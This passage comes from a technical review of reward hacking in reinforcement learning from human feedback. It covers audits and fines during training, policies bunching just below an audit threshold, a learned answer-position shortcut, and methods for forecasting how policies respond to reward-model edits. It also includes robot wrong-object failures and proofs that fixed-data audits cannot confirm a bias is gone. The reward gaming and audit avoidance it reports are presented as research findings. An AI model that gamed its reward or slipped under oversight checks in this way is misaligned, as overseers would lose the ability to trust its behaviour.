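$F$ sets the fine, and $\tau$ is the tolerance, which 90% of the reference policy's responses stay within. A response that exceeds $\tau$ by 0.1 loses 0.5 points at $F = 5$ and 5 points at $F = 50$. These audits change the reward, so they create a new regime instead of measuring the old one.

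All the audited runs used Qwen for both the policy and the reward model. The gold reward was now part of training, so it could no longer be a neutral measure of quality. Wang and colleagues instead had two Gemma 4 models, from an unrelated family, compare the final policy's responses with the reference policy's.

| Audits during training | Responses checked | Fine F | Win rate over reference policy | Capture index |
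|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |

The three random versions have the same expected fine, because $pF = 1$ in each, but making audits ten times as frequent still raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). This may be partly because a few responses with huge fines can dominate an update when audits are rare. The measures can also give very different results, since rare audits halved the capture index but hardly improved the responses in the judges' view.

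A targeted audit checks a response whenever the Qwen reward model scores it above the Llama reward model by more than a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the reference policy's responses would be audited. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more, and the share audited rose to 8.2%. A figure measured on the reference policy can therefore go out of date even when the reward models and the threshold stay fixed. The rate of random audits doesn't change in this way because it doesn't depend on the responses.

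Otherwise, targeted audits had no clear advantage over random ones. They beat random audits at $p = 0.05$ by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −1.0 to 5.3, and targeted audits also used more checks. Per thousand checks, random audits added 0.28 points to the win rate and targeted audits added 0.26.

A policy can also learn to avoid crossing a fixed threshold. Spain's tax authority monitors firms more strictly once they report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, found an unusual number of firms just below that line, a pattern economists call bunching, and estimated that firms reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average to stay under it. Revenue data from a country without the rule would show no bunching at €6 million, however many firms they covered.

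Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the gap between the two reward models' scores. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of gaps around the threshold, excluding the range just below it, and measured how many more responses fell in that range than the curve predicted. The excess was 3.7% with targeted audits and 0.1% with random ones, a difference of 3.6% with an interval from −0.2% to 7.6%.

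If the effect is real, it is a response to the audit rule itself, and the closest thing in these experiments to what Lucas described. The mechanism is different, though, because Spanish firms know about the €6 million line, while the policy has no information about the threshold. Training makes responses just below the threshold more common because they keep their score, while those just above it can lose a lot of reward.

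The interval includes zero, and the method could exaggerate the excess. The curve was fitted partly to responses above the threshold, which the fines also make rarer. This could lower the prediction for the stretch below the threshold and make the excess there look larger. The avoidance was limited to responses near the threshold. The share of responses that triggered an audit rose during training, so the policy did not escape audits on a large scale.

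### Preferences that appear late

A policy can also learn a preference that the reward function doesn't have. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at A. A program computed the reward by checking the chosen letter (plus a small check on format), so every reward was correct. An auditor who moved the correct answer to another position would have found that position had no effect on the reward.

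During training, choosing A and solving the problem earned the same reward. Mishra and colleagues then tested the policies on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions. A Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. The same model trained on shuffled answers chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The base models did not have this preference for A. It emerged during optimization, faster in some models than in others.

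The policies could still do at least some of the mathematics. In about 66% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy's responses, according to a GPT-4.1-mini judge, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the policy selected a wrong one. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning. Another 200 training steps on shuffled questions repaired only some of the policies. The policies from two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter runs still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small general-knowledge test.

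As in the sales-tax example, "A earns reward" was a reduced form that held only while the questions kept their layout. Testing the reward function on shuffled questions would have shown no preference for A. Testing it on the training questions would have shown a perfect correlation between A and reward, but not whether the policy would learn to choose A or to answer correctly. The setup is deliberately extreme, with one perfect confound and no learned reward model, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

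Even a preference built into the reward may take hundreds of steps to affect behavior. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the rent study's) added a fixed bonus of 0.5 to a language model's grades whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy began to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and never did in the other two. Exploitation tended to start later when the feature was more common in bad responses than in good ones. This fits the covariance identity, because the responses that carried the bonus scored worse on everything else. A short trial run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a sensitivity is harmless.

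### Small policies and a gold reward that is also a model

The rent study's policies have 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, and it isn't clear in which direction size would change the results. Mishra and colleagues' larger Qwen2.5 policies mostly resisted the position shortcut. But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a policy with 4 billion parameters to write stories for a judge of the same size that reasons before choosing. The policy's Elo rating, a score a separate evaluator produced from paired comparisons, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, whereas quality in the rent study mostly leveled off. The training method and the type of judge also differed, so size may not explain the difference.

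Wang and colleagues checked three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences. The behavior therefore seems general, but these results don't show whether any reward model's sensitivity changed during training.

The gold reward is a bigger worry, because every rent figure depends on it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two 8-billion-parameter models on questions where each normally scored the correct answer highest, but with the user suggesting a wrong one. The Qwen-based model favored the user's answer 24% of the time and the Llama-based one 31%. Both also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. On the reference policies' responses, the gold reward still scored invented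 details 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below honest uncertainty, so the direction of that difference is probably right, though its size may not be.

Rent measures only disagreement between the smaller reward models and the gold reward, so it would not include faults they share. The smaller models were trained on the gold reward's labels and may have learned its mistakes. Using two gold models helps less than it might because both were trained with the same recipe.

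The gold reward's average sensitivities can also drift. Its two component models correlated at 0.925, but this was measured on responses from the reference policies. Judges from two other families agreed with the gold reward on 85 to 87% of the comparisons that Wang and colleagues used for calibration. That agreement supports it as a rough measure of quality but doesn't test how much it rewards any one feature. The possible drift most weakens the evidence for the reversal in formatting's rent share. People could compare step-600 responses with and without their headings and lists to find out whether the formatting had stopped helping readers by then.

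## Forecasting a policy's response from a reward model

The policies that learned to deflect questions in the rent study show that knowing what a reward model rewards is not enough to predict what a policy trained on it will do. The policy's behavior also depends on which responses it already writes.

The same reward model can change one policy quickly and another hardly at all. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. $V$ is small when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks those responses perfectly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they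 also found that training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward if the imperfect model spread the scores further apart.

Wang and colleagues tested whether someone with the reward model and a sample of the policy's responses can forecast the effects of training. They studied edits, where a developer replaces one reward model with another, continues training, and wants to know beforehand how the policy will change.

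### Two ways to make the forecast

Let $\Delta r = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$ be the change in a response's score, and let $f_k$ be the amount of feature $k$ in the response, such as the number of list markers. By the covariance identity, a small update changes the average of $f_k$ by about $\eta$ times its covariance with the score. Subtracting the change under the old reward model from the change under the new one gives

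$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f_k, \Delta r \mid x)\big],$$

where $s_k$ is the average amount of feature $k$ in the policy's responses. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the learning rate times the number of steps early in training, and $1/\beta$ if the policy reaches its new optimum. Wang and colleagues call this the covariance predictor. It requires only a sample of responses and two scores for each, so nobody has to list the features that the edit affects.

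An auditor who knows only the prices needs a further assumption. Suppose the edit adds $\Delta p_j$ for each unit of feature $j$, whatever else the response contains. Then $\Delta r = \sum_j \Delta p_j f_j$, apart from a constant for each prompt, and substituting this into the formula gives the price predictor:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \sum_j \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f_k, f_j \mid x)\big]\,\Delta p_j.$$

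Covariances between features matter because a higher reward for headers makes responses with headers more common, and those responses may also have more lists.

The two predictors agree if the edit is additive and the list of features is complete. They can disagree when the edit is not additive. Suppose an edit gives one point to any response with $W$ or $Z$ and nothing extra for both. For some prompt, 40% of responses have both features, 10% have only $W$, 10% have only $Z$, and 40% have neither. Among responses with $W$, deleting it removes the point only from the fifth that lack $Z$, so the measured sensitivity to $W$ is 0.2. The sensitivity to $Z$ is the same. Each feature has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.15, so the sensitivities predict a change in $W$ of $(0.25 + 0.15) \times 0.2 = 0.08$ times $\kappa$. The covariance of $W$ with the edit is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6 =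 0.2$, which gives a change of $0.2\kappa$. The sensitivities miss more than half of this change because a response with both features keeps its point when either one is deleted.

The reward model in the forecasting study was not additive either. Deleting both kinds of formatting lowered its score by 0.485 standard deviations, compared with 0.174 for deleting only headers and bold type and 0.028 for deleting only list markers. The gold reward had the opposite interaction. As a result, deleting only headers and bold type raised rent by 0.14, while deleting the list markers as well lowered it by 0.27.

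Measured sensitivities also fail as a forecast when an edit to the reward model increases the reward for a feature that nobody measured. If retraining a reward model to score headers higher also makes it score long responses higher, because they tend to contain headers, that increase is part of $\Delta r$ but isn't captured by any measured sensitivity to formatting.

### Implanting known price changes

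To compare the predictors, Wang and colleagues needed edits with known effects on the reward. They set these effects by retraining the original reward model on its 3,000 comparisons plus 2,997 pairs in which one text was a copy of the other with something deleted. Four types of deletion had about 600 pairs each: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. The remaining 600 pairs differed by one random sentence, which kept the reward for ordinary content from drifting.

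Let $d_i$ be the original reward model's score for the undeleted text in pair $i$ minus its score for the other text. To increase the sensitivity to feature $k$ by $c_k$, Wang and colleagues trained a new model to prefer the undeleted text with probability $\sigma(d_i + c_k)$ on that feature's pairs and $\sigma(d_i)$ on all others. They also trained a placebo model with $\sigma(d_i)$ on all pairs, which reproduces the original sensitivities. Comparing a treated model with the placebo removes any effect of retraining itself.

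Four features, each set high or low, give 16 possible combinations. Wang and colleagues used a fractional factorial design with eight of these, in which the settings of the other three features determine the setting for resource lists. Each feature is still high in four models and low in four, so its effect can be separated from the others'. However, the design cannot distinguish an interaction between headers and lists from one between summaries and resource lists.

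The runs started from six policies that had already trained for 600 steps against the original reward model. Each policy trained for another 50 steps against the placebo, then branched into nine runs of 200 steps, one for the placebo and one for each of the eight edits, for 54 runs in total. Runs from the same branch point started with the same weights and used the same random seed and prompt order, so the difference from the placebo run measures the policy's response to the edit. Before any of the 54 runs began, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts at every branch point, scored them with all nine reward models, and fixed the forecasts and the main analysis.

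### The same price change on two sets of responses

While checking the implants, Wang and colleagues measured each change in reward twice, once on responses from before reinforcement learning and once on responses from the six trained policies. The reward models' weights were the same both times. Each row of the table covers four edits, and the changes are measured in standard deviations relative to the placebo.

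| Implanted change | Responses before reinforcement learning | Trained policies' responses |
|---|---|---|
| List markers, price raised | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| List markers, price lowered | −0.73 to −0.99 | −0.20 to −0.38 |
| Headers and bold, price raised | 0.61 to 0.83 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| Headers and bold, price lowered | −0.69 to −0.79 | −0.45 to −0.87 |
| Closing summary, price raised | 0.65 to 0.74 | 0.10 to 0.35 |
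| Closing summary, price lowered | −0.41 to −0.48 | −0.14 to −0.46 |

This is the most direct evidence of drift in either of the group's studies. Measuring the four increases for list markers on early responses would have overstated them by a factor of 1.7 to 3.8 for the trained policies. The increases for headers largely held, but two of the four decreases shrank by about 40%. For any one edit, the changes for headers and list markers differed by at most 0.04 across the six trained policies, so the drop for list markers is not an accident of one training run.

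The table shows the change in reward from deleting the whole feature. If reinforcement learning made the lists longer, the change per marker fell by even more than the table shows.

It isn't clear why the reward for lists drifted so much more than the reward for headers. Substitution between the two would lower the reward for lists as headers became more common, but it would lower the reward for headers as well. The implants may be part of the reason, because Wang and colleagues built the deletion pairs from responses written before reinforcement learning. The reward models therefore learned the new rewards on text like that in the middle column and may not have applied them fully to heavily formatted text. A sensitivity that a reward model acquires from ordinary preference data might drift less or more.

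### How much each predictor explained

Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts by the explained share,

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \Delta s - \kappa\hat{s}\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta s\rVert^2},$$

where $\Delta s$ contains the observed changes relative to the placebo, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\hat{s}$ contains the forecasts. Predicting no change at all would score zero. The table gives the shares for steps 160 to 200.

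| Feature | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Both predictors used responses from the branch points, so the 50% figure applies to freshly measured sensitivities. For the four features with implanted sensitivities, the forecasts for 20 of the 24 average changes had the same sign across all six starting policies, and both predictors got the direction of all 20 right.

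Length accounted for most of the difference between the two predictors. One edit reduced the reward model's sensitivities to headers, lists and summaries. Since formatting tends to accompany length, the sensitivity predictor implied that responses would become shorter by 0.47 standard deviations. They became longer by 1.28, and the covariance predictor had forecast an increase of 0.62. When Wang and colleagues added the sensitivity to an ordinary sentence, the share explained by the sensitivity predictor rose from 50% to 73%, while the covariance predictor's share stayed at 82%. On the four formatting features without length, covariance explained 81% and sensitivities 75%. Sensitivities did better, by 69% to 38%, in a version that they had not planned, with a single $\kappa$ for those four features. The result therefore mainly shows that a list of sensitivities may omit what matters most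 for the policy's response, and is less evidence against using sensitivities at all.

All these figures exclude two edits that raised the reward model's sensitivity to summaries and lowered its sensitivity to headers. With these edits, 48% and 30% of responses reached the length limit, and the analysis plan excluded such runs. Including them leaves the covariance predictor at 83% and lowers the sensitivity predictor to 15%, so the exclusion didn't favor the covariance predictor.

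A more important qualification is that Wang and colleagues fitted $\kappa$ to the outcomes, with one value per feature, so they fixed the directions and relative sizes of the forecasts in advance but not the overall scale. Their test on real upgrades removes this advantage by keeping $\kappa$ at its values from the factorial runs. They replaced the original reward model with one of three better ones: two Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and a Llama model trained on 20,000. The covariance predictor explained 66% of the response and got all seven stable directions right. With $\kappa$ fitted again, it explained 77%, compared with 30% for prices. The forecast was weakest for the Llama upgrade, where the policy added about 3.5 times as many headers as forecast, though the forecast increase was small.

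The forecasts also worked with GRPO. To match that method, Wang and colleagues divided the scores in the covariance formula by their spread within each prompt. The adjusted formula explained 75% of the response, compared with 55% for the measured sensitivities.

### How far a policy moves

The fitted values of $\kappa$ were between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that $1/\beta$ implies at $\beta = 0.005$. A short calculation gives the expected path toward the optimum. For one feature $f$, write the policy as $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_0 e^{\theta f}$, where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the branch point. A price change $\Delta p$ pulls $\theta$ upward at a constant rate, and the KL penalty pulls it back in proportion to $\theta$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

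$$\Delta s(t) \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\,\Delta p.$$

The initial speed is $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\,\Delta p$, which doesn't depend on $\beta$, while the final level is proportional to $1/\beta$.

In 18 further runs, Wang and colleagues increased the reward for headers and lists at three values of $\beta$. Formatting initially grew at about the same speed each time, as the formula predicts. The final increase was 7.4 pieces of formatting per response at $\beta = 0.0025$, 6.0 at 0.005 and 3.9 at 0.01. The formula predicts that a fourfold increase in $\beta$ would cut the final increase to a quarter, but it fell only by about half. The curves fit well if training also pulls the policy toward its starting point with a strength of 0.0065 on top of $\beta$. Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the curves. When they tested it in new runs, they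 found an extra pull of 0.0029 after increasing the reward and none after reducing it. Forecasting the size of a change therefore still requires an earlier training run for calibration.

### How long the forecast lasts

Rent is a property of a response, so it can replace $f_k$ in the covariance predictor. The predictor then forecasts whether an edit will raise or lower rent, and we don't need to guess which features the policy will use. The table gives the forecast and the observed change in rent for each of the six remaining factorial edits. The forecast is the covariance without $\kappa$, so only the signs and order of the forecasts can be compared with the observed changes.

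| Prices raised | Prices lowered | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, summaries | Lists | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers, resource lists | Lists, summaries | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four | None | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers, lists | Summaries | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| None | Headers, lists, summaries | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| Lists, resource lists | Headers, summaries | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

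At steps 20 to 30, the predicted order of the six edits was right except for one swapped pair of neighbors (Spearman rank correlation 0.94). Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings would match this well or better. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edit in the last row lowered rent the most at first but raised it the most by the end. A short trial run would have led to the same wrong forecast, because the observed ranking at step 25 was nearly the reverse of the one at step 200.

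About 5% of random orderings of six edits would give a rank correlation of −0.77 or lower, so one batch would be weak evidence of a reversal. The reversal recurred when Wang and colleagues equalized the spread of scores across the reward models (1.00 early, −0.60 late) and again under GRPO (0.89 early, −0.83 late). But those batches reused the same six edits, and each used only three starting policies. They show that the reversal is repeatable for these edits, not that it is common among edits in general.

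The three real upgrades kept their order both early and at step 200, with rent falling most under the Qwen model with 80,000 comparisons and least under the Llama model. The direction of the change in rent is better evidence, because three upgrades can only be ordered in six ways. Across all six starting policies, all 18 forecasts of that direction were correct in both periods. The same covariance also ranked 13 of the rent study's penalties and audits by their effect on rent, with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100, though Wang and colleagues already knew those outcomes when they designed the calculation. For the gold reward, the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.51.

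The reason some rankings reversed is less certain, because most of the relevant analyses were done after the results were known. The late rise in rent came almost entirely from a fall in the gold reward, which changes in the five measured features did not explain. The rise was largest where the policy had moved furthest from the branch point, as measured by KL divergence. The two edits that reduced the reward for headers moved the policy most, and header use fell two to three times as much as forecast. None of the real upgrades reduced that reward.

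Wang and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, then tested the explanation in 27 new runs by raising or cutting the reward for headers and lists by equal amounts. As expected, the policy moved further after the cut than after the raise at each of three values of $\beta$. But the gold reward did not fall correspondingly with the distance the policy moved, so half of the explanation failed.

At step 400 of these runs, with both reward models still frozen, they sampled new responses at two values of $\beta$ and recalculated the covariance between formatting and the score change. This covariance is the policy's incentive to add formatting. At $\beta = 0.02$, under the reward model retrained to reward formatting more, the incentive had fallen to 0.68 times its value at the branch point, about the same as on the placebo policy's responses. Under the one retrained to reward formatting less, the incentive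 to remove formatting had grown to 2.08 times its original value. At $\beta = 0.005$, this second incentive had changed sign for all three starting policies, so a reward model retrained to reward formatting less now favored adding it, relative to the placebo.

This last analysis was exploratory, although Wang and colleagues wrote down its criteria before sampling. They don't know why the sign changed, but the policies involved wrote responses 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo policy's. The covariance predictor doesn't assume that features are additive, but it is still an average over one policy's responses, and like any such average it can stop being valid as the policy changes.

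### Forecasts from other training runs

The forecasting study used policies with 1.7 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule from the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion. Suppose a share $\pi$ of responses shows some behavior, and these responses score $g$ standard deviations above the others in their group. The behavior's average advantage is then $g(1-\pi)$, and that of the alternatives is $-g\pi$. Each kind of response is reinforced only as often as the policy samples it, so with a learning constant $c$ the log-odds $L$ of the behavior change at the rate

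$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

In the idealized update that Wang and colleagues used, the log-odds would grow at a rate that doesn't depend on $\pi$. A behavior in 1% of responses would therefore increase about 25 times more slowly at first, in percentage points, than an equally rewarded behavior in half of them. This would make a short trial run even less informative about rare behavior.

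Reflection AI fitted $c$ on one run and used the same approach to forecast how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a baseline that used only the best score the starting policy reached in several attempts. Those correlations are for reward rather than behavior. For misbehaviors, Reflection AI reports that the rule correctly predicted which would grow and which would shrink under different reward functions, and that its developers used such forecasts to suppress unnecessary formatting.

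Forecasting when a behavior will take over is harder. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded the step at which half the responses exploited one. Policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The same starting policy could reach it at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median step for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when using five real runs of each recipe. The simulator is accurate, but it is fitted to training runs on the same pool of problems, and an auditor with only a reward model and a starting policy doesn't have those runs.

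Policies that developers have already trained on other rewards can also help. By the closed form for the optimal policy, $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $r_k/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, $r = \sum_k \alpha_k r_k$, its optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha_k}.$$

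In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) estimate the weights by regressing the new reward on the old policies' log-ratios, and use the fit on held-out responses to decide whether to trust the result. Among rewards outside the original set, 3 of 23 forecasts with a good fit failed, compared with 15 of 27 with a poor fit. A failed forecast neither recovered half of the reward gain nor ended closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Because the method produces text, not just a number, an auditor could in principle measure sensitivities on an approximation of the later responses. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method reproduces unintended effects, such as rare failures missing from the calibration sample.

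### Opening the wrong drawer

Robots provide a clear case in which a reward model's accuracy does not predict a policy's response. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that uses eight camera frames to estimate the probability that the robot followed its instruction. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one, which Luo and colleagues call a wrong-object failure.

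Their forecast uses the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy. Under weak optimization pressure, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. The starting policy's successes averaged 0.64, its wrong-object failures 0.61, and all its attempts 0.32. Most attempts moved nothing very far and scored low, so they should become less common while successes and wrong-object failures both become more common.

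Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the wrong-object rate by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of the drawer's position raised success by 13.9 points and left the wrong-object rate about the same. The usual checks would have missed the problem, because success rose and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, though it scored a random success above a random wrong-object failure only 54% of the time. On a physical robot, the wrong-object rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

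Luo and colleagues worked out that explanation after the Robometer drawer runs, but they made their predictions for a stacking task beforehand. The robot had to put a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose between the cubes by position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes. In one of three arrangements, decoy stacks scored higher than correct ones (0.67 compared with 0.55), and training raised their share from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rule predicted that decoy stacks would not increase, and their share fell from 18% to zero.

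Choosing the comparison is the part of the method that requires judgment. In the arrangement that only swapped the cubes, a completed stack of either cube would presumably still have scored well above the average attempt, so the rule used for drawers would have raised a false alarm. Deciding which outcomes trade off against each other requires watching the policy, because they can't be identified from the reward model's scores.

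With that choice made, the predicted direction was right in all nine studies with full fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. They describe the rule as only a first-order guide for full fine-tuning, since fine-tuning also creates new behavior. They also ran a restricted version in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, so the closed form applied almost exactly. In two of those runs with strong optimization, wrong-object failures had the highest scores, so they came to dominate and success fell. Across the restricted drawer runs with Robometer, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between an outcome's score and the overall average, and 0.10 with how well Robometer initially separated successes from wrong-object failures.

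## What an audit on fixed data cannot establish

The forecasts for edited reward models started from samples of the policy's own responses. Most reward-model benchmarks contain only a fixed set of responses that other language models wrote, but developers use them to check whether they have removed a bias from a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a fixed set can show whether the bias is gone, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in it.

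### Correcting one attribute

A common correction estimates how strongly the score relies on an attribute and subtracts that amount. If $g_i$ is the regression coefficient on attribute $\phi_i$ in the audit data, the corrected reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

After the correction, rerunning the same regression on the same data gives a coefficient of exactly zero on $\phi_i$ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The correction therefore passes this audit regardless of how it affects the policy.

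To see what it can do, suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $c$. The reward is $a_1$ times length plus $a_2$ times confidence, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying the reference density by the exponential of the reward and completing the square gives an optimal policy with the same variances and correlation but new means:

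$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = a_1 + c\,a_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{confidence}] = c\,a_1 + a_2.$$

With both weights at 1, average length and average confidence are both $1 + c$. Removing the weight on length changes average length to $c$ and average confidence to 1, so average confidence changes by $-c$ although its own weight stays the same.

| Correlation c | Length, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Change in confidence |
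|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | −0.5 |

At $c = -0.5$, this policy's longer responses tend to be less confident, so rewarding length also lowered its average confidence. Removing the length reward doubles that average.

A benchmark would show none of this, because $c$ is the correlation in the policy's own responses and the benchmark contains none of them. If length and confidence are uncorrelated in the benchmark responses, the regression gives weights of 1 and 1 before the correction and 0 and 1 after it, in all three rows.

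### Five outcomes

Whether the correction was worthwhile also depends on quality. Suppose quality is a third attribute, with a weight of 1 in the reward model, a correlation of $s$ with length and none with confidence, and that the true reward is quality alone. Removing the weight on length then changes average quality by $-s$. Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by the change in true reward and by whether any other spurious attribute shifts. An attribute is spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other attributes are fixed.

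| c | s | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent non-op |

Some of these labels fit badly. In the last row, the correction lowers average length by a full standard deviation and harms nothing, which many developers would count as a success. The definition also ignores the direction of a shift. At $c = 0.5$ and $s = -0.3$, confidence falls and quality rises, but the definition still counts this as contaminated success. Lamparth and colleagues' numerical example of harmful substitution also has a positive correlation, so the second spurious attribute becomes less common. Readers who see the word "substitution" should therefore check whether the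 other bias grew.

### The two theorems

The first theorem keeps the audit data, the reward model, the correction, the true reward and $\beta$ the same, and changes only the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference policies for which the correction ends in success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, much as in the first four rows of the table. Since the audit data are identical, so is every score computed from them, including ranking accuracy, win rates, calibration, regression coefficients and any combination of these. Knowing the true reward doesn't help because the missing information is how often the policy writes each kind of response.

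The theorem has less force when the audit responses come from the reference policy, because those samples do contain $c$ and $s$. The covariance predictor from the forecasting study would then give a change in confidence of $-c$, which is exactly right here. An auditor could also reweight the samples to match the optimal policy. In the two-attribute example with $c = -0.5$, that policy is 0.5 nats from the reference policy, so 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 3,700. At $\beta = 0.25$ the distance is 8 nats, and about ten of the 10,000 samples would typically carry most of the weight. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and state their result for audit data that differ from the reference policy's output, as standard benchmark data do.

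Benchmarks that use only rankings also cannot detect changes in the spread of the scores. A correction usually changes that spread, and optimization depends on it. With $c = 0.5$, removing the weight on length cuts the variance of the two-attribute reward from 3 to 1. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the training time needed for a given gain in reward, and this cut would raise that bound by about 44%. A developer who sees little change in the policy after a short run might then credit the correction when the actual cause is slower training.

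The second theorem is that an auditor can determine the outcome by adding responses from two optimized policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by averages over those responses. But it shows how much an auditor needs, namely two trained policies, a trustworthy measure of quality, and a list of the other attributes that might shift. Lamparth and colleagues note that even a clean result shows only that nothing on the list shifted. Averages can also miss a change, for example if half the responses become longer and half become shorter.

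Both theorems assume that training reaches the KL-penalized optimum and that scores and attributes are bounded. They also assume that no attribute is an exact linear combination of the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. Real text satisfies the last condition only roughly. For example, a three-word reply has little room for exclamation marks. The division of attributes into spurious and non-spurious is also crude. Length often carries some information about quality, so it may not count as spurious, and a shift toward longer replies would then go unrecorded.

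*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about accuracy. As Lamparth and colleagues summarize it, a bound on a reward model's average error cannot in general guarantee low regret, which is the true reward lost by optimizing the learned one. For example, if a policy writes an odd answer once in 100,000 times and the reward model scores it three points too high, that adds only 0.00003 points to the average error before optimization, but optimization can make the answer common.

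### Explanations without a correction

An auditor who only reports sensitivities faces part of the same problem. In the two-attribute example, one unit of confidence adds one point to any response's score, so this sensitivity is structural for any change of policy. But the optimal policy's average confidence could be anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on $c$. Optimization can even reduce an attribute that always raises the score. If confidence had a weight of 0.3 and $c$ were −0.5, the optimal policy's average confidence would be 0.2 below the reference policy's.

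A sensitivity can therefore stay valid and still fail to predict behavior, and a surprising policy is no evidence that the sensitivity changed. The first theorem doesn't show that sensitivities drift, because its proof uses rewards that are weighted sums of attributes. If the attribute list is complete, such a reward has the same regression coefficients on every set of responses.

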